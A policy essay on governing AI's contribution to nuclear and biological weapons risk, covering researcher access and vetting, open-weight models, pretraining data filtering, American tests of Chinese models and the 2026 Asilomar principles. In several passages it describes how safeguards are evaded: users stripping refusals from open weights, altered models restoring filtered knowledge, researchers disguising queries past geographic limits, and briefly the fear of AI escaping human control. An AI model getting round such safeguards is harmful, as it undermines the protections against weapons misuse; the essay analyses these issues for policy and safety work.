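More than a hundred researchers signed an open letter supporting the safe harbor proposal. After reading a draft of it, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to academic research on model safety. But the companies have mostly expanded programmes they control, which Longpre and colleagues considered an inadequate substitute. OpenAI's biology terms let it end a customer's access at its "sole discretion", which is close to the opposite of a technical safe harbor.

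The proposal covers AI safety research in general, but testing models for weapons risks would need more than it offers. A company can promise not to sue, but it cannot stop a prosecutor from enforcing export law or the laws on nuclear secrets. A successful test may also leave a dangerous answer on the researcher's laptop. A safe harbor for this work should therefore require testers to stop once the model has clearly begun to help, report the result privately and publish only a general description.

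### Impostors and leaks

One argument for wider access is that it would help with defence. Companies that screen DNA orders have to recognise dangerous ones, including designs nobody has seen before, and a model that refuses to discuss dangerous sequences is of little use to them. Wider access would also bring in testers from outside the few biosecurity groups that AI companies already rely on.

But the people a company most needs to keep out may have excellent credentials. Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which found that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state can apply for access through a real institute with real publications. Checking an applicant's organisation works much better against lone attackers, who have no institution behind them, but it also excludes honest freelancers and students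 for the same reason.

Behavior is another clue to a user's intent, though it can mislead. In 2026 Anthropic cut off a group of researchers who had got around its geographic restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Anthropic does not know whether they wanted a weapon, and a legitimate virologist in a country where Claude is unavailable might do the same things to get an answer. As filters block more legitimate work, more legitimate researchers will disguise their questions, which makes a disguise weaker evidence of bad intent.

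Leaks become more likely as a programme grows. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through Anthropic's invitation-only cybersecurity programme in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). If each organisation in a programme of that size had a 1% chance per year of letting its access fall into the wrong hands, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, compared with about 18% for 20 organisations. The 1% is invented, but even careful vetting will not prevent every leak in a large programme, so the company also has to notice misuse quickly and limit what any one account can do.

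The Federation of American Scientists lists among its policy options access that depends on the level of risk, combined with monitoring for unusual behavior. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, also treats access to specialised biology software as something for developers to manage.

### Who should do the vetting?

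Companies do most of the vetting now. Their advantage is that they can see how a customer uses the model and can cut off access within minutes. But they should not make the final decision on which independent testers get access, because they would be choosing their own critics.

A government knows more than an AI company about front companies and foreign weapons programmes, but it also has its own interests. The White House's request to keep new models from British testers shows how easily an ally's researchers can lose access. Nationality rules based on export law would make this worse, since many of the people who check compliance with weapons treaties are not American.

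An independent body would be a better choice to decide who counts as a legitimate researcher. Universities and nonproliferation centres could run it together, with funding from several governments and foundations. It would confirm each applicant's identity and purpose and hear appeals. The AI company would still monitor use, and a government could object to an applicant seeking access to the most dangerous capabilities. The body would need insurance or legal protection, because few universities would vouch for a stranger if they had to pay for any resulting harm.

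The analyst with the IAEA report should not have to apply for access. Her problem is that a filter blocks too much, and developers could measure this without using secret information. CNS or VCDNP could collect a few hundred public documents, write the questions analysts normally ask about them, and publish how often each company's model refuses to answer.

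## Open-weight models and developers outside the talks

Anthropic can run a nuclear classifier and vet biologists because Claude runs on computers the company controls. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that control when it publishes the weights and cannot recall the copies. Governments and developers have no common standard for when to release an advanced model openly, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

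Most of the best open-weight models come from China. No Chinese company belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, and none appears to have a testing agreement with CAISI, the American testing centre.

### How far behind they are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) scores models on a common index and finds when a public closed model first reached each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind closed models.

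Other estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, puts the lag at two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). CAISI (2026) placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). None of these estimates measures how much models help with weapons, where the lag could be shorter or longer.

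### DeepSeek as a turning point

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed well and had cost far less than OpenAI's, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*. Three months later, Yanliang Pan and Daihan Cheng argued in *Unleashing AI for Peace* (2025) that R1 had upset the usual thinking about AI and weapons. Pan was a research associate at CNS, and Cheng was a master's student at CNS's parent, the Middlebury Institute.

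Pan and Cheng reasoned that only a few very rich companies had been able to build and run the best models, so a government could hope to supervise them. DeepSeek's model was cheap to train and ran on local hardware, and anyone could alter it. As a result, nobody could detect misuse, enforce safeguards or verify what a user did with it. They concluded that governance modelled on nuclear inspections was no longer enough.

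Open models had been closer to the frontier before DeepSeek released R1. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the closed models when it came out in 2024, while R1 was 130 days behind. With R1, a leading open model came from a company outside the Western arrangements, whereas Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

Just Security published an argument that DeepSeek had changed access to models much more than it had reduced the need for computing power. That argument has held up fairly well. CAISI used cloud servers with some of Nvidia's most powerful chips to test a Chinese open-weight model in 2026. Small open models run on a single good computer, but the strongest ones don't, so many users will probably rent machines or use a version that another company hosts. Supervision has become harder, but it is still possible because those hosting companies could run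 their own classifiers.

### A tax on risk

Pan and Cheng borrowed their alternative from climate policy. They treat added weapons risk as an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on people who neither make nor buy a product. Factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing is one example. Pan and Cheng want AI companies to pay for the added weapons risk.

Their proposal has three parts:

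- A global tax on AI developers and consumers would rise with a model's assessed contribution to CBRN risk. The revenue could pay for detecting and countering proliferation.
- Companies could offset their share of the cost by funding nonproliferation research and education, or by building tools for weapons specialists.
- Responsible developers would form a club with tax credits and free trade in chips. Governments would put moderate export controls on companies outside it that neglected the risk, and tariffs on countries that did.

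Nobody can measure weapons risk nearly as well as carbon emissions, a problem for the tax that Pan and Cheng partly concede. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial was consistent with anything from a slight hindrance to more than doubled success, so its results could support either a refund or a large tax bill. It is also unclear what to tax when a company gives its model away and cannot count the copies.

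Politics is a further difficulty. Pan and Cheng describe the main nuclear forums as gridlocked, yet they want the UN General Assembly to set up an expert group and the 2026 NPT review conference to discuss incentives for industry. That conference ended in deadlock. Security Council Resolution 1540 gives them a firmer legal basis, since it already obliges every state to adopt and enforce laws against proliferation by non-state actors. It also calls on states to develop ways to work with industry, but does not require them to. Pan and Cheng want governments to affirm that the resolution's mandate extends to AI.

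The club might attract Chinese developers, because American export controls limit the chips they can buy. But the US government would have to relax those controls, which it maintains for other reasons, including military ones.

Offsets are the most practical part because a company could start without a treaty. They would also make AI companies contribute to protection that the Vienna talks had left mainly to nuclear operators. The danger is that a company treats an offset as permission, even though a useful tool for customs officers does not cancel out the help its model gives to someone growing a virus.

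### What the models can do for nonproliferation

Pan and Cheng also argue that governments undervalue what AI could contribute to security. The NNSA has used AI for years to monitor foreign nuclear testing and proliferation. Two American national laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Sandia, are developing a model to spot irregularities in data from plants that reprocess spent nuclear fuel, so that IAEA inspectors learn early about a possible diversion of nuclear material.

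Language models are especially promising for export controls, where much of the work is reading. An official may have to match a vague description on a shipping form to a long legal list and find out who the buyer really is. Models could flag listed items, investigate buyers and search far more transaction records than people can. Toshiba already uses machine learning to compare customers' names with export control lists. Models that interpret images could help border officers recognise sensitive goods.

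An open-weight model is the better choice for some of this work because an inspectorate could run it on its own computers and keep states' confidential data there. A rule that ended open release would take this option away from treaty inspectors.

### Review before release

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, so it has more reason to seek an outside opinion before releasing it. Before OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested copies altered in ways a malicious user might alter them, and outside experts reviewed its testing method. OpenAI judged that even the altered copies stayed below its High threshold for biological and chemical risk. It also judged that the models added little to the biological abilities of open models already available.

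Moonshot made a similar comparison for hacking when it announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company had removed cyber-related data from the model's training and said it did not want to publish a model that was better at hacking than any already in existence. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own test, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures, but still did better than its predecessor. The article reports no such step for biological, chemical or nuclear knowledge.

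Comparing a new open model with existing ones is sensible for a single release but weak as a rule for a whole industry, because small increases in danger add up. If the rule allows each new model to be 5% more dangerous than the last, a difference each developer can fairly call marginal, the danger could grow by 63% after ten releases (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63) without anyone breaking the rule. A fixed limit avoids this, but weapons experts would have to help set it and developers would have to accept it.

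The EU's rules for models with systemic risk also apply to open-weight models, but an order to withdraw such a model would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Users can remove a published model's refusals, so a developer might do better to ensure that the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They worked at Oxford, Britain's AI Security Institute and EleutherAI, a non-profit that publishes open models.

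The researchers' software first searched every training document for terms common in text about dual-use biology, and passed more than 90% of documents without further checks. In the stricter version of the experiment, the researchers left out every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and put back those it judged harmless. The classifier added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

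The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and one on the full collection. It tested them with public multiple-choice questions about harmless biology that stands in for dangerous knowledge. A program that always picked the longest answer would have scored 46% on this test, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model could not compare the options.

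On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. When they tried to restore the missing knowledge by altering the models, filtering withstood these attempts more than ten times as long as safeguards added after training. Adding false biology to the training text gave no clear benefit.

Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies, and no combination of defences that O'Brien and colleagues studied withstood every attack. They point out that someone who can find the text could read it without a model. This argument applies less to a novice, who may need the text explained, and OpenAI's testers had identified that kind of explanation as a main risk of GPT-4.

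The models were also small. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot places in the three-trillion-parameter class, is more than 400 times as large. A larger model might work out more of what the filter removed, although early evidence suggests otherwise. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites work by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced unwanted ability more in larger models, but the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

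Later work suggests that developers can go beyond filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) actively suppressed medical knowledge while a model was training, using it as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Restoring it in a one-billion-parameter model took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

Weapons experts can contribute to this approach by helping decide what to remove, which does not depend on watching users. O'Brien and colleagues avoided that decision by using an existing test as their target. An overly broad filter would make a model useless to vaccine researchers, and once the weights are public, the developer cannot make an exception for a vetted laboratory as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The developer of a closed model could keep the removed material in a separate database for trusted users. The NNSA's list of nuclear risk indicators might be a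 useful starting point for the filter, but giving it to a Chinese developer would raise secrecy and export control problems.

Outsiders also need a way to check how companies filter training data. Several leading companies had said by 2025 that they did such filtering, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what it removed or how it judged the result.

### American tests of Chinese models

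CAISI does not need a Chinese company's permission to test a model that the company has published. Z.ai, another Beijing developer, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers. It finished testing on July 8 and published a summary on July 17.

GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The model answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models in the comparison, but less often than other Chinese models. Z.ai had published no results of its own on safeguards.

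The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct. For an open-weight model, accuracy matters more. CAISI acknowledges that users who run the model themselves can remove its refusals, so a refusal rate mainly describes how the unaltered model responds. The assessment included general science tests, on which GLM-5.2 did well, but no test of chemical or nuclear weapons risk. CAISI's earlier evaluation of another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, covered hacking, software, science and mathematics.

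CAISI may have further weapons results that it keeps secret, but its published work on Chinese models contains less than biosecurity officials would want to know, and it comes out after the models have spread. British and American developers can fix weaknesses that government testers find before release, whereas Z.ai could use CAISI's findings only for its next model.

### Commitments and tests in China

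Seventeen Chinese companies have also signed voluntary safety commitments coordinated by the AI Industry Alliance of China, according to China Daily. In February 2025 leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety & Development Association, which they presented as China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and reports on Chinese policy in English.

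The Chinese government's guidance has moved in the same direction. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework covered open models and catastrophic risks much more extensively than the first version. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, version 3.0 followed in September 2026, the same month that Concordia reported a warning from China's AI regulator about AI and biology. As guidance, the framework binds companies less than the EU's law does.

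Nuclear proliferation gets little attention in this material. A Chinese government white paper on arms control mentioned AI and dual-use chemicals but no other way that AI might contribute to CBRN misuse (Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). China is one of the five recognised nuclear powers and has many nuclear experts, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the omission.

Testing is more advanced for biology and chemistry. Concordia AI's monitoring platform tests models from 15 developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic, for biological, chemical, hacking and loss-of-control risks (*10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*). Readers can use it to compare Chinese and American models on the same tests, a comparison that neither country's government offers for chemical risk. In August 2026 Concordia announced that its risk scores had risen severalfold and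 that several models had crossed a key threshold. The China Academy of Information Communications Technology, a state-backed institute, added tests of frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026, according to Concordia's *AI Safety in China #26*.

The Chinese government could restrict open release. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), Reuters reported in July 2026 that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, possibly by banning public release. Graham Webster argues in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* that officials evidently did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. Open models also bring China users and goodwill abroad. Appealing to China's own exposure to a pandemic is therefore more likely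 to work than asking it to give up an advantage over American companies.

### Who talks to whom

Nonproliferation researchers do have a channel to China, but mainly through arms control specialists. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association have taken part in unofficial expert talks on biosecurity, known as Track II talks. In February 2026 they published the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*.

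The statement calls for joint work to assess biological risks, including those from AI, and for technical safeguards on AI tools for biology. It also calls for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and the customers who place them. The statement is not binding, and no AI company signed it, but both governments could require the screening under their own laws without first settling their rivalry over AI. It covers only misuse by non-state actors, which makes agreement easier but leaves out anything either country suspects the other's government of doing.

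Contact between the Chinese and American governments has increased. They launched an AI dialogue in May 2026, and Presidents Xi and Trump met in the autumn. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that several agencies in each country have a claim to the subject and that no American institution clearly owns model evaluation. This complicates the talks, because a biosecurity official in either country may struggle to find a counterpart in the other.

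Direct cooperation is weakest with Chinese developers. Chinese and foreign researchers meet at events such as Concordia's safety forum in Shanghai, where open weights were on the agenda in July 2026. But no Chinese developer appears to have announced that foreign weapons specialists tested a model before its release, as Gryphon Scientific did for Anthropic. An American expert who tested a Chinese model might breach export law by telling the developer what the model got right. A Chinese institute could test the models without that problem, then compare methods and general findings with foreign specialists.

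### What a lead of some months is worth

If dangerous abilities reach open models within half a year, sceptics can reasonably ask what negotiating safeguards with Anthropic or OpenAI achieves. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it said could give significant uplift in biology, on June 9, 2026. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. Kimi scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index, so Fable 5's overall lead over open models had lasted at most 148 days. The index doesn't measure dangerous biological abilities, and Kimi may be weaker in that area, but plans shouldn't assume that it is.

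Supporters of engagement reply that those months are useful. AISI describes the gap as advance notice of what will soon be available without a closed developer's protections. In 148 days, a company that screens DNA orders could improve its software and a health agency could review its plans, but a parliament would have trouble passing a screening law. The notice is of little use unless closed developers let experts test their models and share what they find, so the spread of open models is a reason for more engagement with those developers.

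Once an open model is good enough for a particular attack, a closed developer's lead protects only against more difficult attacks, because someone who needs only that level of help gains nothing by waiting for a better model. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models, so persuading one or two to hold back would not be enough.

Safeguards on closed models still stop some people. The five worrying cases that Anthropic described in September 2026 involved people using Claude, which the company monitors, when they could have downloaded a capable open-weight model. People often use what is convenient, and some do not know they are being monitored. States and well-organised groups are much less likely to overlook the monitoring.

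Physical barriers don't depend on which model an attacker uses. They are highest for nuclear weapons, because a model can't supply enriched uranium, and VCDNP's report relied on this when it gave most of the responsibility to nuclear operators. The barriers are lower in biology, and the best evidence that novices fail at laboratory work comes from models of mid-2025. That makes the DNA screening in the American and Chinese experts' statement more urgent. A company that screens orders can refuse a suspicious one whether the customer planned it with Claude, Kimi or a textbook, but the protection is incomplete while other suppliers are free not to screen.

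## The Asilomar conference of 2026 and the search for a standing forum

On April 8 and 9, 2026, CNS brought more than 100 people to the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California, to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. They came from AI companies, US national laboratories, several foreign ministries, universities and think tanks, according to the centre's announcement, *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026). Most earlier efforts had involved only two or three of these groups.

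The organisers want the conference to grow into a permanent forum, which they call the Asilomar Process. In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that companies may be the first to notice a new ability in a model, but that weapons experts are needed to judge whether it is dangerous. They want both groups to decide together which abilities need closer scrutiny or limits.

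Several speakers had worked on earlier efforts. Ian Stewart, who wrote the 2024 framework, and Sarah Case Lackner, who co-wrote the report on the Vienna workshops, spoke about reducing the risks. Filippa Lentzos, who had helped write up the experiment with drug-discovery software, was on the opening panel. The programme, CNS's *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), lists speakers from only two leading developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It does not list other attendees, so other developers may have sent people too.

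CNS thanked one individual donor, George C. Lee II, a Middlebury graduate, for supporting the event. The Vienna talks had depended on money from the AI companies' association.

### Between extinction and a "bomb in a cave"

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, describe two common fears about AI. One is that AI itself could wipe out humanity or escape human control. The other, which the organisers call the "bomb in a cave", is that a terrorist group or a technically weak state could use AI to build a weapon otherwise beyond it. They think most of the risk lies between these two.

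Their examples include a technically advanced country that uses AI to solve the last engineering problems in building a bomb, and a nuclear power that uses it to design better warheads. They also worry that leaders might trust an AI system's reading of an enemy's intentions during a crisis.

The organisers are right that this middle ground has had less testing. Most published trials measure how much a model helps people with little training. The NNSA's work with Claude may have gone further, but its results are secret.

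But the middle ground is very broad. A chatbot's developer can reduce the help the chatbot gives a foreign weapons engineer. The developer can do much less about a general who relies too heavily on a warning system, because that depends mainly on the military that buys and installs the system. A forum that covers both subjects will need different experts for each, and its participants may be able to act on only one.

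### Seven principles and how to break them

On June 18 the organisers published seven principles. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) makes clear that the conference secretariat adopted them after hearing the discussions. Neither the participants nor the companies and governments they work for adopted them. Under the programme, discussion groups were to consider possible principles "if time permits", and the closing session discussed the subject along with several others.

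These principles are unrelated to the general AI principles from an earlier meeting at the same site, which the Future of Life Institute describes in *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017).

The secretariat did not explain how anyone would judge compliance. The examples below show what a breach of each principle might look like.

| Principle | A fairly clear breach | Why it may be hard to establish |
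|---|---|---|
| 1. AI must protect human survival | A developer knows that its model helps people make biological weapons and releases it without safeguards | Almost any model that is good at science lowers some barrier a little |
| 2. Nuclear weapons use decisions must remain under meaningful human control | A military lets software order a launch | These systems are secret, and an officer may simply approve whatever the software recommends |
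| 3. AI governance must strengthen nonproliferation and strategic stability | A nuclear power refuses all talks on AI and crises | The secretariat sets no minimum and gives the duty to nobody in particular |
| 4. AI developers must contribute to anticipatory risk governance | A leading developer releases a model without testing it for weapons risk | Developers may test in private |
| 5. AI-enhanced monitoring and verification must be responsible and ethical | Inspectors accuse a country because of an AI result that nobody can explain | Inspectors often cannot publish their evidence |
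| 6. AI governance must be globally inclusive | A government cuts off foreign users and does nothing about why other countries want dangerous capabilities | Governments can usually cite a security reason |
| 7. AI must not enable disinformation or attacks on nuclear and biological facilities | A company's model produces a realistic fake report of a nuclear strike on request | Someone may have made the fake with an open-weight model that leaves no trace |

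Whether Anthropic followed the first principle when it released Claude Fable 5 depends on how the principle is read. The model could give significant uplift in biology, so Anthropic released it with a filter. Anthropic broke the principle if it applies to the model alone, but probably kept it if it applies to the product that people can actually use, at least until somebody gets past the filter.

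Under the second principle, governments should deploy new intelligence, surveillance and nuclear command systems only when these are "shown to decrease the risk of nuclear weapons use". This is the strictest test in the document, and few systems could pass it because the best evidence would come from crises that have not happened yet.

The sixth principle was relevant on the day it appeared because the US order cutting foreign nationals off from two Anthropic models was still in force. That order concerned hacking, so the principles do not directly cover it, but a similar order over biological weapons would be hard to reconcile with them. The secretariat wants governments to pair such restrictions with efforts to reduce the reasons for seeking dangerous capabilities, but a letter that gives a company no time to respond is unlikely to include them.

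### What developers would owe

In the fourth principle, which matters most for cooperation with AI companies, the secretariat writes that developers of the most advanced models bear "a special responsibility" for anticipating nuclear and biological risks.

The secretariat says AI companies should assess new abilities before release. Outsiders could easily check whether they do if companies published the date of each assessment, the method and the names of any outside testers. The duty is not new for biology, where Anthropic and OpenAI already tie safeguards to the results of such tests and European law requires such tests. It is weaker than those rules because the secretariat does not say what result should delay a release.

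The duty would have more effect in the nuclear field, which Anthropic does not mention in its test summaries for two recent models. A company that tests only for biological risk would do half of what the secretariat asks.

Developers should also recognise how new abilities may change the incentives to acquire or use weapons. This is harder than measuring whether a person grows cells faster with a model, because no laboratory trial can show whether a defence minister has become more tempted to start a secret programme. Engineers are poorly placed to make that judgement, so a company would have to consult political scientists and former intelligence analysts before a major release.

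Finally, developers should support stronger oversight as the risks increase. Anthropic proposed mandatory testing in June 2026, while Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice in 2025. Meta could reply that it objected only to that code, but any company can say the same about any law. It would be more useful to ask each company which binding rule it supports.

The secretariat adds that companies' "legal, financial, and institutional obligations" should reflect the priority of preventing extinction. Yanliang Pan, who helped write the principles, had earlier proposed taxing AI companies for the weapons risk they create. The principles do not propose such a tax or mention liability or insurance. The fourth principle is worded so vaguely that a company could endorse it without changing anything.

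### The case for worrying about states

The organisers accept that small groups are a legitimate concern, but say the bomb in a cave "should not define the field of vision". They cite Allison and Herzog (2025), *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, for the claim that AI could help technically advanced states. Stephen Herzog also helped write the principles, so the study does not independently confirm the organisers' case.

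Allison and Herzog compare how well a state can hide a nuclear weapons programme with how well other countries and inspectors can find it. They give each side a score and subtract one from the other to get the Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P is the score of the state that wants to hide, D is the score of those looking for it, and t is the number of years from the start. The index begins at 20 − 50 = −30. Allison and Herzog chose these numbers, which do not measure anything directly, to represent the common view that detection is well ahead today.

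They assume that P grows along an S-shaped curve, because companies improve AI and manufacturing tools all the time for commercial reasons:

P(t) = 120 / (1 + 5e^(−gt))

The growth rate is g. The ceiling of 120 stands for physical limits, since even perfect software cannot produce uranium. D rises in jumps, because governments have tended to improve detection after a shock such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. In the standard case, D gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven.

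The index then determines the chance that anyone finds a secret programme:

chance of detection = 0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

This chance falls from about 98% when the detectors lead by 10 points to about 12% when they trail by 10. The results therefore depend almost entirely on when P overtakes D.

Allison and Herzog also need an estimate of how often states start secret programmes. They assume that about ten capable states each have a 0.5% chance of starting one in any year, which gives a rate of 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. The historical record since 1991 gives a similar figure if one leaves out programmes that began earlier.

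| Initial doubling time of tools that help a state build and hide a weapon | When P overtakes D | Chance of at least one undetected programme in ten years | The same chance after a large, early investment in detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | year 6.3 | 16% | under 1% |
| 25 months | year 4.4 | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | year 1.1 | 33% | 32% |

P is ahead for the last 3.7 years of the decade, when detectors miss about 90% of programmes. Multiplying 0.05 by 3.7 and 0.9 gives 0.17 undetected programmes, which means about a 16% chance of at least one. This is close to the first result.

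The large investment adds three jumps of 10 to 12 points, in years one, three and six. It works very well against slow growth, but against the fastest growth it keeps the detectors ahead for only about four more months.

In another version, states start up to four times as many programmes once they see that detection is failing. In the fastest case, the chance of an undetected programme is then 76%, or 59% with the investment. Allison and Herzog conclude that if AI advances that fast, governments would gain more from controlling the technology and giving states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

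They present the index as a way to structure the problem, not as a forecast. The growth rate is the weakest assumption. They took the seven-month figure from how fast some AI abilities have been doubling, but a model can become much better at mathematics or programming without making an enrichment plant any harder to see from a satellite.

One of their results also does not fit their formula. They report that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest cases. In the formula, risk is proportional to the maximum chance that a programme goes undetected, so lowering that chance from 90% to 85% should reduce the risk by only about 6%.

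Montgomery, a scholar cited by Allison and Herzog, doubts that states would find AI easy to use for this purpose. Complex technology and weak institutions slowed earlier weapons programmes, even when the hardware was available. Allison and Herzog reply that AI is now so common that most states already have people who know how to use it. That is true of chatbots, but running a weapons programme takes much more than knowing how to use a chatbot, so Montgomery's objection is still strong.

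The study includes only states, so it cannot show that they deserve more attention than lone actors. A better argument is that a lone actor with perfect advice still has no enriched uranium, while a country with its own enrichment plant may lack only some engineering knowledge. That makes the organisers' claim persuasive for nuclear weapons, but it is much weaker for biology, where a small group would face fewer material barriers.

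If states are the main nuclear concern, developers need to test differently. A trial with novices cannot show what a model adds to a team of experienced engineers, who are better at asking precise questions and noticing wrong answers.

### The 1975 meeting and Pugwash

The organisers chose Asilomar partly because biologists met there in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had already called for a pause in some of this work until they understood the risks better.

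Those biologists controlled the technology because they ran the laboratories and could stop their own experiments. The US National Institutes of Health paid for much of the research, and in 1976 it issued safety guidelines that researchers had to follow to keep their grants. Congress considered a law but never passed one, so the guidelines did not bind private companies.

The organisers also take inspiration from the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 and later won the Nobel Peace Prize. Pugwash brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss nuclear weapons. Governments controlled those weapons, but the scientists could work out ideas with colleagues from the other side and take them home to officials. Binding rules came later, in treaties between governments such as the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, though it is hard to say how much Pugwash contributed.

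The 1975 meeting is a poor model for the Asilomar Process, despite the shared location, because companies now hold the most advanced AI models. An OpenAI employee on a panel usually cannot stop a release, and a company that holds back may lose customers to one that does not. No single funder can discipline the whole industry as the National Institutes of Health disciplined university laboratories.

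Pugwash is a better model because its participants prepared ideas that others had the power to adopt. But much of its value came from including the rival side, and the 2026 programme listed no speaker from a Chinese or Russian institution. A Stanford researcher covered China. Shaw, Herzog and Potter acknowledge that a process dominated by powerful Western states and their richest companies would lack legitimacy.

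### Why not use the treaties?

The organisers say they want to strengthen the existing treaties, not replace them. But they doubt that the nuclear and biological treaties can deal with AI quickly, and the NPT review conference of May 2026 supports that doubt. Negotiators removed all the language on AI from the draft final document and still failed to agree on the document. These conferences work by consensus, so a few determined governments can block almost anything.

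The UN General Assembly, which can act by vote, adopted a resolution in December 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, as Herzog and colleagues note. Such resolutions are not binding, and this one was about controlling existing weapons, not their spread.

Chemical weapons are a partial exception. The OPCW has a permanent Scientific Advisory Board, which can start studying a new technology without waiting for every member state to agree on a text. The board's temporary working group on AI produced a report in March 2026, a month before the conference, and the organisers cite it in discussing how AI could help people check compliance with treaties.

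The conference and its principles covered nuclear and biological weapons but not chemical ones. This was a missed opportunity, since AI companies already test for chemical risks and the OPCW has inspectors and a scientific board. The Asilomar Process could follow the OPCW's example by appointing a small, permanent group of scientists to advise the other treaty bodies on AI.

International AI summits have moved faster than the treaties. Governments have held summits on AI safety since 2023 and a separate series on military AI, but Shaw, Herzog and Potter think weapons of mass destruction can receive too little attention on such broad agendas.

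There is no standing forum, although there are plenty of meetings. For example, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* draws on a series of meetings the federation held with the Future of Life Institute. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange of warnings leaves out governments and weapons experts, and the American task force TRAINS leaves out companies and think tanks.

A yearly conference would not be enough by itself. Open-weight models can catch up with leading closed ones in about half a year, so a dangerous ability could spread between conferences. To decide which abilities need limits, participants would need to see some models before release, be able to meet within days, and have a secure place to discuss what they had seen.

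### Too few people who know both fields

Any such forum would need people who understand both weapons and AI models. Shaw, Herzog and Potter say that few people are qualified and that competition for them is intense.

AI companies are among the keenest competitors for weapons experts. In January 2026 Anthropic was advertising for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, with a doctorate in chemistry or a similar subject, according to Konrad's *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* (2026). In March, Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) reported on a post with the same title and explained that the new employee would help train Claude. The pay was $245,000 to $285,000 for someone with at least five years' experience, according to The Jerusalem Post. By July OpenAI was offering $295,000 to $445,000 for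 a researcher on biological and chemical risks, according to Axios' *Help wanted* (2026).

These hires give companies knowledge that they used to get from outside testers. Richard Johnson, who spoke at Asilomar for OpenAI, had overseen Pentagon policy on nuclear weapons and on countering weapons of mass destruction, according to Claremont McKenna College's *Richard Johnson*. Someone with that background knows what would alarm a weapons official and whom to contact about it.

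But every specialist who joins a company leaves one fewer to check its work from outside. Axios concluded that talent was going to the private sector instead of government. Think tanks probably find it even harder to compete, so the independent side of a future forum could lose expertise to the companies' side.

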